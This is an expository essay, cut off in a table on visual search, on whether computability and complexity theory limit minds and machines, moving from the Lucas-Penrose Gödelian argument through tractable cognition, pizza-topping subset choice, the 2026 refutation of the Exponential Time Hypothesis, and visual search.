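1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so whatever it can put forward as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic, since people can.
3. If the machine is consistent, there is a sentence G that it cannot prove.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
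5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not avoid the problem, because it produces a different machine, with a new sentence of its own that it cannot prove. A machine that automatically keeps adding such sentences forever still follows a definite rule, so Gödel's method applies to it too. Turing had objected that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he needed only to refute each proposed machine as it came up, because mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine, implies that some particular machine can do everything a mind can.

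### Who knows that they are consistent?

Most critics attack the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove this conditional itself, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas's person therefore has an advantage over the machine only if the person knows that it is consistent. Putnam made this point early on, and it remains the most damaging objection.

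In a 1990 lecture, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) compared the contest between mind and machine to a two-stage examination. Anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency. If the proposer does, the human can accept this and conclude that G is true. If not, the machine isn't a serious candidate, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that 0 equals 1.

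This is too much to ask of the mechanist. We can be sure that an enormous number has prime factors without being able to name them, and someone might likewise have good reason to think that the brain is a machine without knowing which one. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, David Chalmers (1995) adds that if somebody told the machine that it was consistent, it could draw the same conclusion as the person.

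The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a related difficulty in 1967. Writing down G for a system requires understanding the system in detail, and a system that captured a whole mind might be too complicated to understand that well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he thought we can infer at most that either no formal system captures people's arithmetical ability, or one does but nobody can comprehend its specification. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, or computers, could help. They could, but the mechanist can then propose a machine that models the whole team.

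Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". We drop a contradiction when we notice one, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. That fairly describes a machine whose contradictions are easy to find, but a contradiction that is hard enough to derive might never turn up in a lifetime. Lucas himself pointed out that naive set theory had seemed like common sense but turned out to be inconsistent. His final reply was that a mechanist who thinks reason is inconsistent is not entitled to offer reasons. That may be a good reason not to defend the view, but the view could still be true.

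C. H. Whiteley applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he doesn't assert it, it is true and everybody else can see that it is. So humans, like machines, apparently can't consistently assert some truths that others can see.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose, more cautious than Lucas, first argued that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound, that is, to prove only truths. Chalmers accepts this, but it leaves open the possibility that our reasoning follows a sound procedure we cannot recognise as sound. Penrose thought we would recognise it, since we could inspect its axioms and rules one by one. Chalmers answers that the procedure might be a simulation of an entire brain, which has no neat list of axioms to inspect.

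In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) conceded that such a procedure is logically possible but called it far-fetched. He argued that it would have to settle questions that cannot be settled from the standard axioms of set theory, and that nothing in our ancestors' lives would have selected for that ability. He thought natural selection must instead have favoured a general capacity for understanding. A mechanist can agree and add that this capacity is computational.

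Penrose's second argument does not require anyone to recognise the procedure. Suppose some system F captures my mathematical reasoning. I trust my reasoning, so on this supposition F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ must then be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

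Chalmers takes this argument seriously, but finds the fault in its premise that we know with certainty that we are sound. Any reasoner that knows what it believes, can draw simple inferences, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent will contradict itself when it considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". It can work out that believing the sentence would lead to a contradiction. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it doesn't believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so the reasoner now believes it and is inconsistent. The contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty about its own consistency, whether or not it is a machine.

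Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if we consider only claims that a particular Turing machine never halts, and Chalmers's sentence is not such a claim. As an example of a reasoner that can safely trust itself, Penrose described one that by definition asserts all the true claims of this kind and no false ones. Human mathematicians have no such guarantee. As Feferman explains, a formal system proves no false claims of this kind exactly when it is consistent, and no consistent system can prove its own consistency. Anyone who assumes that people can be certain of their own consistency is therefore already assuming most of what Penrose set out to prove.

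Feferman's criticism carries weight because he shared Penrose's conclusion. He thought a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible because mathematicians find proofs through insight and rules of thumb, never by checking every possible derivation. But he found that Penrose's argument did not strengthen his view. Feferman also claimed that machines cannot share mathematicians' understanding, which is harder to maintain now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Raatikainen lists a series of logicians, beginning with Gödel and Turing, who judged the straightforward versions of the Gödelian argument flawed.

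### Gödel's either/or

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He claimed that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human reasoning could ever settle them. The idea is that if the mind is a consistent machine, people cannot prove its Gödel sentence, even though the sentence is true. Koellner calls this claim "Gödel's Disjunction" and stresses that it does not rule out that the mind is a machine.

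Many philosophers accept Gödel's disjunction. *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions (2020)* cites Leon Horsten and Philip Welch as saying there is a consensus that Gödel's arguments for it are definitive, but disagrees, arguing that no conclusion about human minds can follow from mathematics alone. The logician George Boolos also doubted that the idea of a mind being a Turing machine is clear.

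In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth (2019) objects that Gödel's reasoning applies only to people who never make a mistake and reason solely by formal rules. In a formal system, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so the argument does not apply even approximately to people who are nearly always right. People also often make large errors. In experiments on estimating magnitudes, about a third of participants were off by roughly 30,000 per cent.

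Charlesworth's own theorem does without infallibility. He treats a person, or a group, as a function from questions to answers, and counts only the first answer to each question. The answers can be wrong and can contradict one another. For every such entity, at least one of two things is true:

- No Turing machine can accurately simulate its answers.
- There is a particular machine about which the entity cannot give the right answer when asked whether that machine halts.

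The proof adapts Turing's. Suppose a program gives exactly the same answers as a woman called Ann. We can build a machine D that runs the program on the question "Does D halt?", then loops forever if the answer is "yes" and halts if it is "no". The program's answer is therefore wrong, and so is Ann's, because she gives the same one. Ann has to choose between two opposite claims because someone who called every statement true would never miss a truth.

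The theorem is sound, but it implies little about real people. It applies equally to a rock, which answers no questions. The question Ann fails to answer correctly refers to a machine that contains a complete simulation of her, so she would probably die before she finished reading the machine's description. And since Ann answers only finitely many questions in her life, a machine could simply store her answers. The second alternative is then true of her simply because she never answers most questions.

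### A table of every conversation

David Boyer used the same fact against Lucas, pointing out that a machine could reproduce everything any person ever produces. Lucas replied that this works only after the person is dead, because a model of a living person has to cover everything the person might still do.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes a lookup table that could reproduce a person's behavior in conversation. People usually decide that someone else is conscious after a few seconds or minutes, so there is some limit to how much information two people would exchange first. Aaronson generously puts it at $10^{20}$ bits. The table lists every possible conversation up to that length, most of them gibberish, along with what a given person would do next in each. Because the table is finite, a Turing machine or even a finite automaton can store it. If the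 person would reply that some Gödel sentence is true, the table contains that reply. Limits on what is computable therefore cannot prevent a machine from behaving exactly like that person in any conversation they could have.

The table is absurdly large even for short exchanges. Suppose that a conversation has 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, and uses an alphabet of 30 symbols, enough for the letters, a space and some punctuation. The number of possible conversations is

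$$30^{1000} = 10^{1000 \times \log_{10} 30} \approx 10^{1477}.$$

Aaronson cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about $10^{122}$ bits. Even with one bit per entry, a table of that size could cover conversations of at most 82 characters. Each additional character makes the table 30 times as large.

Penrose had anticipated something like the table, and objected that a computer might also produce the right answers by luck, without understanding any of them. Aaronson thinks this objection abandons Lucas and Penrose's original claim, that there is a task people can perform and computers can't. If we have to look inside the computer to see whether it understands, computability theory no longer helps, because it is only about which tasks machines can perform.

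Someone in Penrose's position could still object that the table needs too many resources. They could conjecture that any program able to pass for a person needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no program can do much better than the table. If so, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a brain. Aaronson considers this the only coherent way to argue that machines cannot match human behaviour. He saw no good evidence for the conjecture, and thought there was little hope of proving it while nobody can prove even that P differs from NP. The evidence against it has since grown, because language models can hold conversations of many thousands of characters on a few machines without such a table, even if they imitate people imperfectly.

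Aaronson concludes from this that anyone who claims machines cannot behave as people do has to discuss the time, memory and program length that the behaviour requires. He calls a program efficient if a system the size of a brain could run it. Human conversations are limited in length, but he argues that, in so far as it makes sense to imagine longer and longer ones, the interesting question is whether the resources needed grow polynomially or exponentially with length.

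Some philosophers go further and claim that efficiency matters for understanding. They argue that a program small enough to exist could pass for a person only if it had something like concepts and the ability to learn and reason, whereas the table needs none of these. Aaronson finds the idea very interesting but does not endorse it. It would mean that two systems with identical behaviour differ in whether they have minds because one is smaller.

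### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Computational complexity also helps with the opposite worry, that calling the mind a computer is true but trivial because everything is a computer. Putnam argued in 1988 that a rock implements every finite automaton, and Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

Whether a wall adds or subtracts can depend on how we label its states. We can label four possible states of a wall 0, 1, 2 and 3. The laws of physics turn each of them into a different state a minute later, and we can label those later states 1, 2, 3 and 0, in that order. Under these labels the wall adds 1, going back to 0 after 3. If we instead label the later states 3, 0, 1 and 2, the same wall subtracts 1. With enough states, we could choose labels under which it plays chess. Searle concluded that whether something computes depends on an observer's interpretation, so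 computation cannot explain thought.

Chalmers parodied the argument with a cake recipe, which is only a string of symbols and so, by the same logic, could never lead to anything crumbly. His direct answer was that a system implements a program only if it would have gone through the right steps from other starting points, and only if the separate parts of the program's state correspond to separate parts of the system. The first condition rules out labels that somebody attaches afterwards to the one sequence of states a rock actually goes through. The four-state wall meets the first condition, because its labels cover every starting point we chose, but fails the second, because each label applies to the wall as a whole.

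Aaronson asks what would happen if we tried to use such a system, for example a waterfall, to choose chess moves. We would have to translate the position on the board into a starting state of the water, let it fall, and translate the final state back into a move. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. All the computation happens in the translation. Likewise, to read 2 + 1 off the wall, we have to look up the label on its later state, and whoever wrote the labels had already done the sum.

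This is a conjecture, and it depends on describing the waterfall's states in a reasonable way, since a contrived description could already contain the chess moves. Aaronson replies that every computational problem assumes some choice of description. Factoring a number, for example, is trivial if the number is given as a product of primes.

Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems in P using reductions, the quick translations that define NP-hardness. If the translation may take polynomial time, it can solve the original problem itself, and practically every problem in P counts as one of the hardest. They therefore allow only translations that use very little memory, too little even to store the input. Aaronson proposes a similar rule for claims that one physical process computes the same thing as another, requiring the translation between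 them to be too weak to solve the problem alone. Brains seem to pass this test. When a person plays chess, the eyes turn the board into nerve signals and the hand turns nerve signals into a move, but neither could find a good move without the brain.

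## Choosing the best combination of items

A table of every conversation fails as a theory of how people talk, because no brain could hold it. Theories of much simpler abilities can fail in a similar way. The standard example in the textbook by van Rooij and colleagues is ordering a pizza. The customer may combine the toppings in any way, so a menu of 30 toppings allows more than a billion pizzas. Psychologists call this kind of problem subset choice, and other examples include inviting friends to a party, picking a committee and prescribing several medicines at once.

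One theory of human decisions holds that people choose the option with the highest utility, or value to them. In Marr's terms, this is a computational-level theory. Whether anyone could find the best combination of pizza toppings in time depends on how the value of a whole pizza relates to the values of its toppings.

### Three ways to value a pizza

The most permissive theory allows each pizza to have any value. A customer may love ham and love olives but hate the two together, so knowing the values of some pizzas does not help predict the others. An algorithm therefore has to examine every pizza, because any one it skips might be the best. With 30 toppings, that is the four-month search from the growth table. This argument does not assume that P differs from NP. The theory also has the odd implication that the customer holds more than a billion separate opinions in memory.

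The simplest theory adds up the values of the toppings. If $u(x)$ is the value of topping $x$, a pizza with the set of toppings $S$ is worth

$$u(S) = \sum_{x \in S} u(x).$$

The customer goes through the menu once and chooses every topping with a positive value. With 30 toppings, this takes 30 steps. But this method implies that anyone who likes 20 of the toppings individually will order a pizza with all 20.

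Between the two is a theory in which toppings also interact in pairs:

$$u(S) = \sum_{x \in S} u(x) + \sum_{\{x,y\} \subseteq S} \delta(x,y).$$

Here $\delta(x,y)$ is the amount that having $x$ and $y$ together adds or subtracts. Suppose ham is worth 3, and pineapple and olives are worth 2 each. Ham with pineapple adds 2, pineapple with olives subtracts 5, and ham with olives makes no difference.

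| Pizza | Toppings | Pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ham | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ham, olives | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| pineapple, olives | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| ham, pineapple | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| ham, pineapple, olives | 7 | −3 | 4 |

Someone who considered only the value of each topping would order all three and get a pizza worth 4, when one with just ham and pineapple would have been worth 7. For a menu of 30 toppings, the theory assumes that people know 30 values for toppings and 435 for pairs, which is more believable than knowing a billion values. The theory may still be too simple, since three toppings can interact in a way that no two of them do.

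Choosing the best combination under the pairwise theory is NP-hard. Finding the largest group in a network in which no two people are friends is as hard as finding the largest group of mutual friends, and it can be turned into a problem of choosing pizza toppings. Each person becomes a topping worth 1, and each pair of friends subtracts 1. If a group contains two friends, dropping one of them loses 1 but removes a penalty of at least 1, so some best group contains no two friends, and its value is its size. A fast method for choosing the best pizza would therefore also find the largest group without any pair of friends in any network.

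### The Tractable Cognition thesis

The Tractable Cognition thesis makes this kind of difficulty a general test for theories of cognition. Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, traces the thesis to the fact that brains are physical systems with limited time and memory. If people have an ability, their brains must carry it out within those limits, so a theory is wrong if it describes the ability as a function that can't be computed within them.

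In the 1980s, before the idea had its name, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak used complexity theory to argue that nobody could check all of their beliefs for consistency. In 2001 Marcello Frixione argued that complexity theory restricts which functions cognitive scientists may attribute to people.

To apply the thesis, we need a definition of "tractable". Frixione and many others adopted computer scientists' criterion, polynomial time. Van Rooij named the result the P-Cognition thesis and described it as the dominant view in cognitive science. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued in 2008 that a model has to be tractable in the world people live in as well as in a small experiment, which rules out NP-hard models. On that view, the pairwise theory of pizza is false.

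Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, objected that P-Cognition risks excluding true theories. NP-hardness depends on all the inputs a theory allows, including menus and tastes that never occur in practice. People might compute the best pizza on every menu they meet, but the theory that they do so would still be NP-hard if stated for every possible menu.

*How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) calls a theory an overgeneralisation if it gives the right output for every input within the scope of a cognitive ability but also covers inputs outside that scope. A tractable theory stays tractable when restricted to fewer inputs, and an intractable theory stays intractable when extended to more. An accurate theory may therefore lie between a narrow version that is easy to compute and a broad version that is not, and the theorist has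 to find the boundary between them.

This matters because NP-hardness is so common. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, have used intractability as an argument against symbolic theories, and Bayesians have used it against theories based on logic. Van Rooij points out that connectionist and Bayesian theories are intractable too, and that even theories built on heuristics, or rules of thumb, have trouble beyond toy examples. If P-Cognition ruled out all of these theories as stated, psychology would have few general theories left. The theories could all be wrong, but van Rooij's explanation is more plausible: a formalism expressive enough to describe a general ability can usually also express very hard puzzles, whether or not anyone ever has to solve them.

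A defender of P-Cognition can fairly reply that the theorist should restrict the inputs and then ask whether the restricted theory is in P, but this doesn't help the theorist decide which restriction to try. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues study how to choose a restriction in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, using theories of how people see analogies. They use parameterized complexity, the branch of complexity theory that measures running time in terms of both the input's size and some other feature of the input.

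### Confining the explosion

Suppose a menu has 100 toppings, but only five pairs of them interact for a particular customer. The customer can take one topping from each pair and try every way of including or excluding these toppings, which gives at most $2^5 = 32$ combinations. For each combination, none of the remaining toppings affects any other, so each has a definite value and the customer can pick out the good ones in a single pass through the menu. The customer then keeps the best result.

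With 5 interacting pairs and 100 toppings, this method takes about $2^5 \times 100 = 3{,}200$ steps, or 32 seconds at 100 steps a second. Trying every combination of 100 toppings would take $2^{100}$ steps, about $10^{30}$. In general, the method takes about $2^k \times n$ steps for $k$ interacting pairs and $n$ toppings, so the time grows exponentially with $k$ but only linearly with $n$.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter $k$ if some algorithm solves it in time

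$$f(k) \times n^c,$$

where $f$ can be any computable function, however fast it grows, and the exponent $c$ is the same for all values of $k$. The FPT-Cognition thesis, which van Rooij proposed in place of P-Cognition, defines "tractable" as fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in the situations people face. It accepts every function in P, and some NP-hard functions as well.

The fixed exponent is the important part of the definition. A customer who wants exactly $k$ of 100 toppings could try every group of that size. With $n$ toppings available, the number of groups grows roughly like $n^k$, so each extra topping the customer wants raises the power of $n$. At 100 steps a second, the two kinds of growth compare as follows.

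| $k$ | $2^k \times 100$ steps | Every group of $k$ from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 seconds | 9 days |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 5,500 years |
| 20 | 12 days | 170 billion years |

Problems that seem stuck with the second kind of growth are W[1]-hard. The model case is finding $k$ mutual friends in a network of $n$ people. Nobody has found an algorithm for it that takes time $f(k) \times n^c$, and a problem is W[1]-hard if such an algorithm for it would yield one for the friendship problem. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares the assumption that no such algorithm exists, written FPT ≠ W[1], to the assumption that P differs from NP. Both are unproved, and each supports its own notion of hardness. W[1]-hardness depends on the parameter, so the same problem may be W[1]-hard for one parameter and fixed-parameter tractable for another.

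### Which parameters are believable

Choosing a parameter requires psychological as well as mathematical judgment. If the parameter is the length of the menu, every computable problem counts as fixed-parameter tractable, because $f$ may grow as fast as we like. A small $k$ also doesn't make an algorithm practical if $f$ is enormous. One that takes $2^{2^k}$ steps per topping needs more than four billion steps per topping when $k$ is 5.

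The evidence that a parameter is small also has to be independent of people's success. Otherwise a theorist could explain any success by assuming that the parameter was small and any failure by assuming that it was large. For the pizza, an experimenter could ask people to rate toppings singly and in pairs, count the interactions, and see whether choices get slower or worse as the count goes up. The theory implies that a longer menu should matter much less than more interactions between toppings. Utility maximisation alone doesn't imply this, so the parameterized version is easier to test than the original.

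Van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005), in *Sources of complexity in subset choice*, looked for the features of such choices that cause the explosion. Suppose every topping is worth 1 and every clash between two toppings subtracts 1. One candidate parameter is $p$, the value the customer demands. A pizza worth at least $p$ exists exactly when the menu has $p$ toppings that don't clash with one another. Finding them is the friendless-group problem again, so the choice is W[1]-hard for $p$.

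Another candidate is how much better the customer wants to do than by ordering everything. Call the required improvement $q$. For this parameter the choice is fixed-parameter tractable, and the reason is worth following because it shows where the difficulty goes:

1. Toppings that clash with nothing stay on the pizza. If two toppings clash only with each other, dropping one of them loses 1 and gains 1, so such pairs don't matter either.
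2. The remaining toppings form clusters of three or more, linked by clashes. A cluster of $c$ toppings contains at least $c-1$ clashes, enough to link it all together, and the customer can remove that many by dropping at most half of the toppings.
3. Once we round to whole toppings, the gain is at least $c/4$ for each cluster. So if the clusters contain $4q$ toppings or more, an improvement of $q$ is certainly possible.
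4. If they contain fewer, the customer can try every combination of those few toppings. For $q = 3$ there are at most 2,048 combinations, however long the menu is.

Whether this helps depends on the items being chosen. A host with sixty friends and a few feuds among them can start from the full guest list and needs only a small improvement, so $q$ is small. A pizza with every topping would taste bad, and any edible pizza would be a large improvement, so $q$ is large.

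The number of toppings on a pizza really is small, and it is one of the W[1]-hard parameters. However, a menu of 30 toppings allows only 4,526 pizzas with three toppings or fewer, and a customer considering 100 a second could check them all in 45 seconds. W[1]-hardness implies that this method scales badly as the number of toppings per pizza grows, but people don't order pizzas with 20 toppings.

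### The objection that people face only small menus

The same arithmetic again raises the objection that results about growth imply nothing about inputs of limited size. If menus are always short, an exponential algorithm may be fast enough, in which case NP-hardness does not matter.

Van Rooij has two answers to this. First, many abilities, such as vision, categorisation, language learning and forming beliefs, have large inputs. Second, exhaustive search is too slow even for inputs that sound small. At 1,000 steps a second, checking every combination takes 12 days for 30 items and 35,000 years for 50. The number of possibilities grows even faster when order matters. Ten errands can be done in 3.6 million different orders, yet most people can plan a day that includes them.

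A third answer is that the theory must include the limit and predict that people fail to maximise utility on longer menus. The claim that people maximise utility in general becomes a different claim if it is restricted to small menus once someone calculates the running time.

These are good answers, but the figures in the second are too high because they are based on exhaustive search. An NP-hard problem can still have a solution method faster than trying every combination. For example, the menu problem is already NP-hard when all toppings are worth 1 and some pairs clash, but the customer can shorten the search by starting with a topping that clashes with at least three others. Leaving it out means one fewer topping to decide on, and taking it rules out the ones it clashes with, which means at least four fewer. Once no topping clashes with more than two others, the clashes form chains and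 rings, and the rest of the problem is easy. With $n$ toppings, the number of cases grows at most like $1.38^n$. For 30 toppings that is about 16,000 cases, which take under three minutes at 100 a second, compared with four months for exhaustive search. For 40 toppings it takes a little over an hour, compared with three and a half centuries.

An hour is still too long to spend ordering a pizza, and with 100 toppings even this method takes tens of thousands of years. But a simple trick cuts the time from 3.5 centuries to one hour, even though the problem is still NP-hard. So the small-input objection is right that we can't tell from the label "NP-hard" how long a realistic choice would take. Estimating that requires using the best available algorithm, not exhaustive search.

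Most people probably use some rule of thumb to settle for a good pizza, but that doesn't support the theory that they choose the best one.

### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with $n$ variables grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above 0. Researchers had kept finding algorithms with smaller values of $c$, but under the hypothesis these values cannot fall below some positive limit. The hypothesis seems to give more information about actual running times than P ≠ NP does.

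The assumption had many consequences for other problems. According to Fortnow's 2026 Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation*, it implied that the obvious way of finding $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people, which takes about $n^k$ time, is essentially the best possible. It therefore implied that FPT differs from W[1].

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with algorithms that take time

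$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from polynomial factors. The fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ eventually shrinks towards zero, which is what refutes the hypothesis. The algorithms also do more than the hypothesis forbade, because they count all the settings that work instead of just deciding whether there is one.

Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider confirmed that the statement it proves is the intended one, which a proof checker can't judge. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm of its proof on 16 October without human input. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*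 that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof a month later.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle about switches. Suppose three on/off switches must obey two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. If the rules fell into groups that shared no switches, we could count the valid settings for each group and multiply the counts, which is much quicker than trying every setting. But these two rules share switch 2, and in hard puzzles the rules link all the switches.

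The method adds a number, $T$, that gradually changes the puzzle as it goes from 0 to 1. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend of switches 2 and 3, in the proportions $1-T$ and $T$. At $T = 0$ we have the original puzzle. At $T = 1$ the second rule mentions only switch 3, and the puzzle splits in two. The count is $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ it is 3, which we can compute from the separate pieces, and the slope there is −2. Following the line back to $T = 0$ gives 5, the original count. For larger puzzles the line becomes a curve, which takes more readings to reconstruct. Finding the slopes and their rates of change takes the most computation, because the pieces are separate only at the chosen value of $T$, not at nearby values.

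The saving grows very slowly with $n$. Even if the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, the exponent would be about 0.7 times $n$ for a million variables, and would not fall to a tenth of $n$ until $n$ passed $10^{3500}$, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. The actual constants are worse. Szeider's threshold of $2^{131071}$ applies to the better of OpenAI's two versions. The other is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

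Anthropic's algorithm starts to gain an advantage at smaller sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that in the easiest case, with one condition per variable, it overtakes the best older algorithms at about $2^{33858}$ conditions. The paper then improves the algorithm, lowering that figure to about $2^{420}$. It also proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain any advantage on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. Better engineering can't lower that limit, though an algorithm outside the class might be faster at smaller sizes.

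### What the refutation changes

Some of the lower bounds that lost their support may still be true, but at least one is false. The Cluster Editing problem is to add or remove at most $k$ friendships so that a network splits into separate groups of mutual friends. Theorists had shown, assuming the hypothesis, that the time needed must grow exponentially with $k$. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) uses the new 3-SAT algorithms to show that it can grow more slowly than that.

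The refutation also applies to choosing pizza toppings. Finding the largest set of toppings that don't clash is the problem computer scientists call Independent Set, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists it among the problems that get a subexponential algorithm as a result. The shortest-tour problem does not, because translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speedup disappears. The same seems to happen with many problems whose solution must be connected. Fortnow notes that subexponential algorithms for everything in NP would require a much faster 3-SAT algorithm, with a running time of $2^{n^{o(1)}}$.

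Theorists have proposed replacements for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out any satisfiability algorithm whose exponent is a fixed power of the input length below 1, such as $n^{0.99}$, and the new algorithms are not that fast. Many lower bounds that rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under this assumption, with slightly smaller exponents. Molter instead derives a number of the old bounds from FPT ≠ W[1].

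| Assumption | What it rules out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | polynomial algorithms for NP-hard problems | open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | time $f(k) \times n^c$ for finding $k$ mutual friends | open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | time $2^{n^{0.99}}$ for 3-SAT, or any other fixed power below 1 | open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | time below $2^{cn}$ for 3-SAT, for some fixed $c$ | false |

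The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes little for theories of cognition. The pairwise theory is still NP-hard, because the proof translates one problem into another without assuming how long either takes to solve. Conclusions about people still rest on P ≠ NP, or on FPT ≠ W[1] if they come from a W[1]-hardness result. The hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its failure removes one argument for that assumption. The remaining evidence is mainly that nobody has found an algorithm that would refute it. That was also the main evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it seems reasonable to hold both P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1] a little less firmly.

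The pizza problem showed the same gap between growth rates and actual running times. A subexponential algorithm for choosing toppings exists, but it is useless for any menu short enough to print. The simple method that takes at most $1.38^n$ steps has a worse growth rate but would finish a menu of 30 toppings in minutes. So to find out whether customers could be choosing the best pizza, one should compare the minute or two they spend deciding with the running time of the fastest known algorithm for menus of that length and the number of interactions people report.

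## Finding a target in a visual scene

People often recognise an object in a fraction of a second. Vision also has large inputs, which is why van Rooij cites it against the objection that people face only small problems. In the late 1980s the computer scientist John Tsotsos began to apply complexity theory to vision. He wanted to learn what the brain computes when it searches a scene and why it is structured as it is. His article *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990) starts from the contradiction that the general problem of visual search is intractable, yet people and animals search scenes remarkably well.

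### Known and unknown boundaries

In a typical visual search experiment, people look at a display of items, such as green circles, and say whether it contains an odd one out, such as a red circle. Tsotsos pointed out that the searcher must also decide whether a given part of the image matches the target, which is not trivial when the image is noisy.

Van Rooij illustrates this with a picture of 25 pixels, each with a brightness from 1 (white) to 4 (black). The target is an upside-down Y, and the picture is a noisy copy of it. Each pixel's difference is the gap between its brightness in the picture and in the target, and its correlation is the product of those two brightnesses. A good match has a small total difference and a large total correlation. Both are needed, because minimising the difference alone would mean selecting no pixels, and maximising the correlation alone would mean selecting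 every pixel. For the noisy Y, the total difference is 10 and the total correlation is 115.

If the searcher knows which pixels the target occupies, checking the match takes one pass through them. In what Tsotsos called unbounded search, the searcher does not know this, and any set of pixels may count as a match. Suppose a match requires a difference of at most 5 and a correlation of at least 105. A whole picture of 25 pixels fails because its difference is 10. But leaving out four noisy pixels lowers the difference to 5 and the correlation only to 106, so the remaining 21 pixels match. Trying every possible set would mean checking about 34 million of them. The pixels in a set need not be adjacent. Rensink (1989), in *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match*, explains that this allows for noise and for objects that hide part of the target.

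*The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (Tsotsos, 1989) proved that unbounded visual search, which is not guided by the task, is NP-complete. Search guided by the task takes time proportional to the number of items. With 100 locations, guided search needs about 100 checks, while a brute-force unbounded search might have to check all $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, subsets of locations.

People's search times look like those of guided search. *Efficient Visual Search* (Ahmad and Omohundro, 1991) reports that the original experiments found that people search in parallel for a target with a single distinctive feature. Search time grows linearly with the number of items when only a combination of two features identifies the target, such as the one item that is both red and vertical, though there are exceptions. These experiments do not test unbounded search, because the items stand apart on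 a plain background and Tsotsos's proof depends entirely on not knowing which pixels belong to an object. Searching a sky full of stars for six that form a hexagon is a better example of unbounded search.

### Why the brain might need attention

Tsotsos treated the gap between the two kinds of search as a design problem. A designer of the first visual system, with no idea what it would have to look for, might start with brute force. Tsotsos (2017), in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*, a review of thirty years of this work, puts the cost at

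$$P^2 \times 2^P \times 2^M,$$

where $P$ is the number of locations and $M$ the number of features, such as colour and shape. The first factor is the cost of computing a match, the second counts the subsets of the image, and the third counts the subsets of features. He then looked for changes that would shrink the exponents:

- A pyramid of layers, each coarser than the one below, lets the search start with fewer locations.
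- Neurons that each respond to one compact region reduce the $2^P$ subsets to about $P^{1.5}$ regions.
- Attention picks out some of those regions.
- Separate maps for separate features let the brain ignore the irrelevant ones.

The table applies these changes in turn to a scene with 100 locations and three features, assuming that the top of the pyramid has 25 locations and that attention selects ten regions and one feature.

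| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| none | $10^{35}$ |
| pyramid | $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ |
| compact regions | 625,000 |
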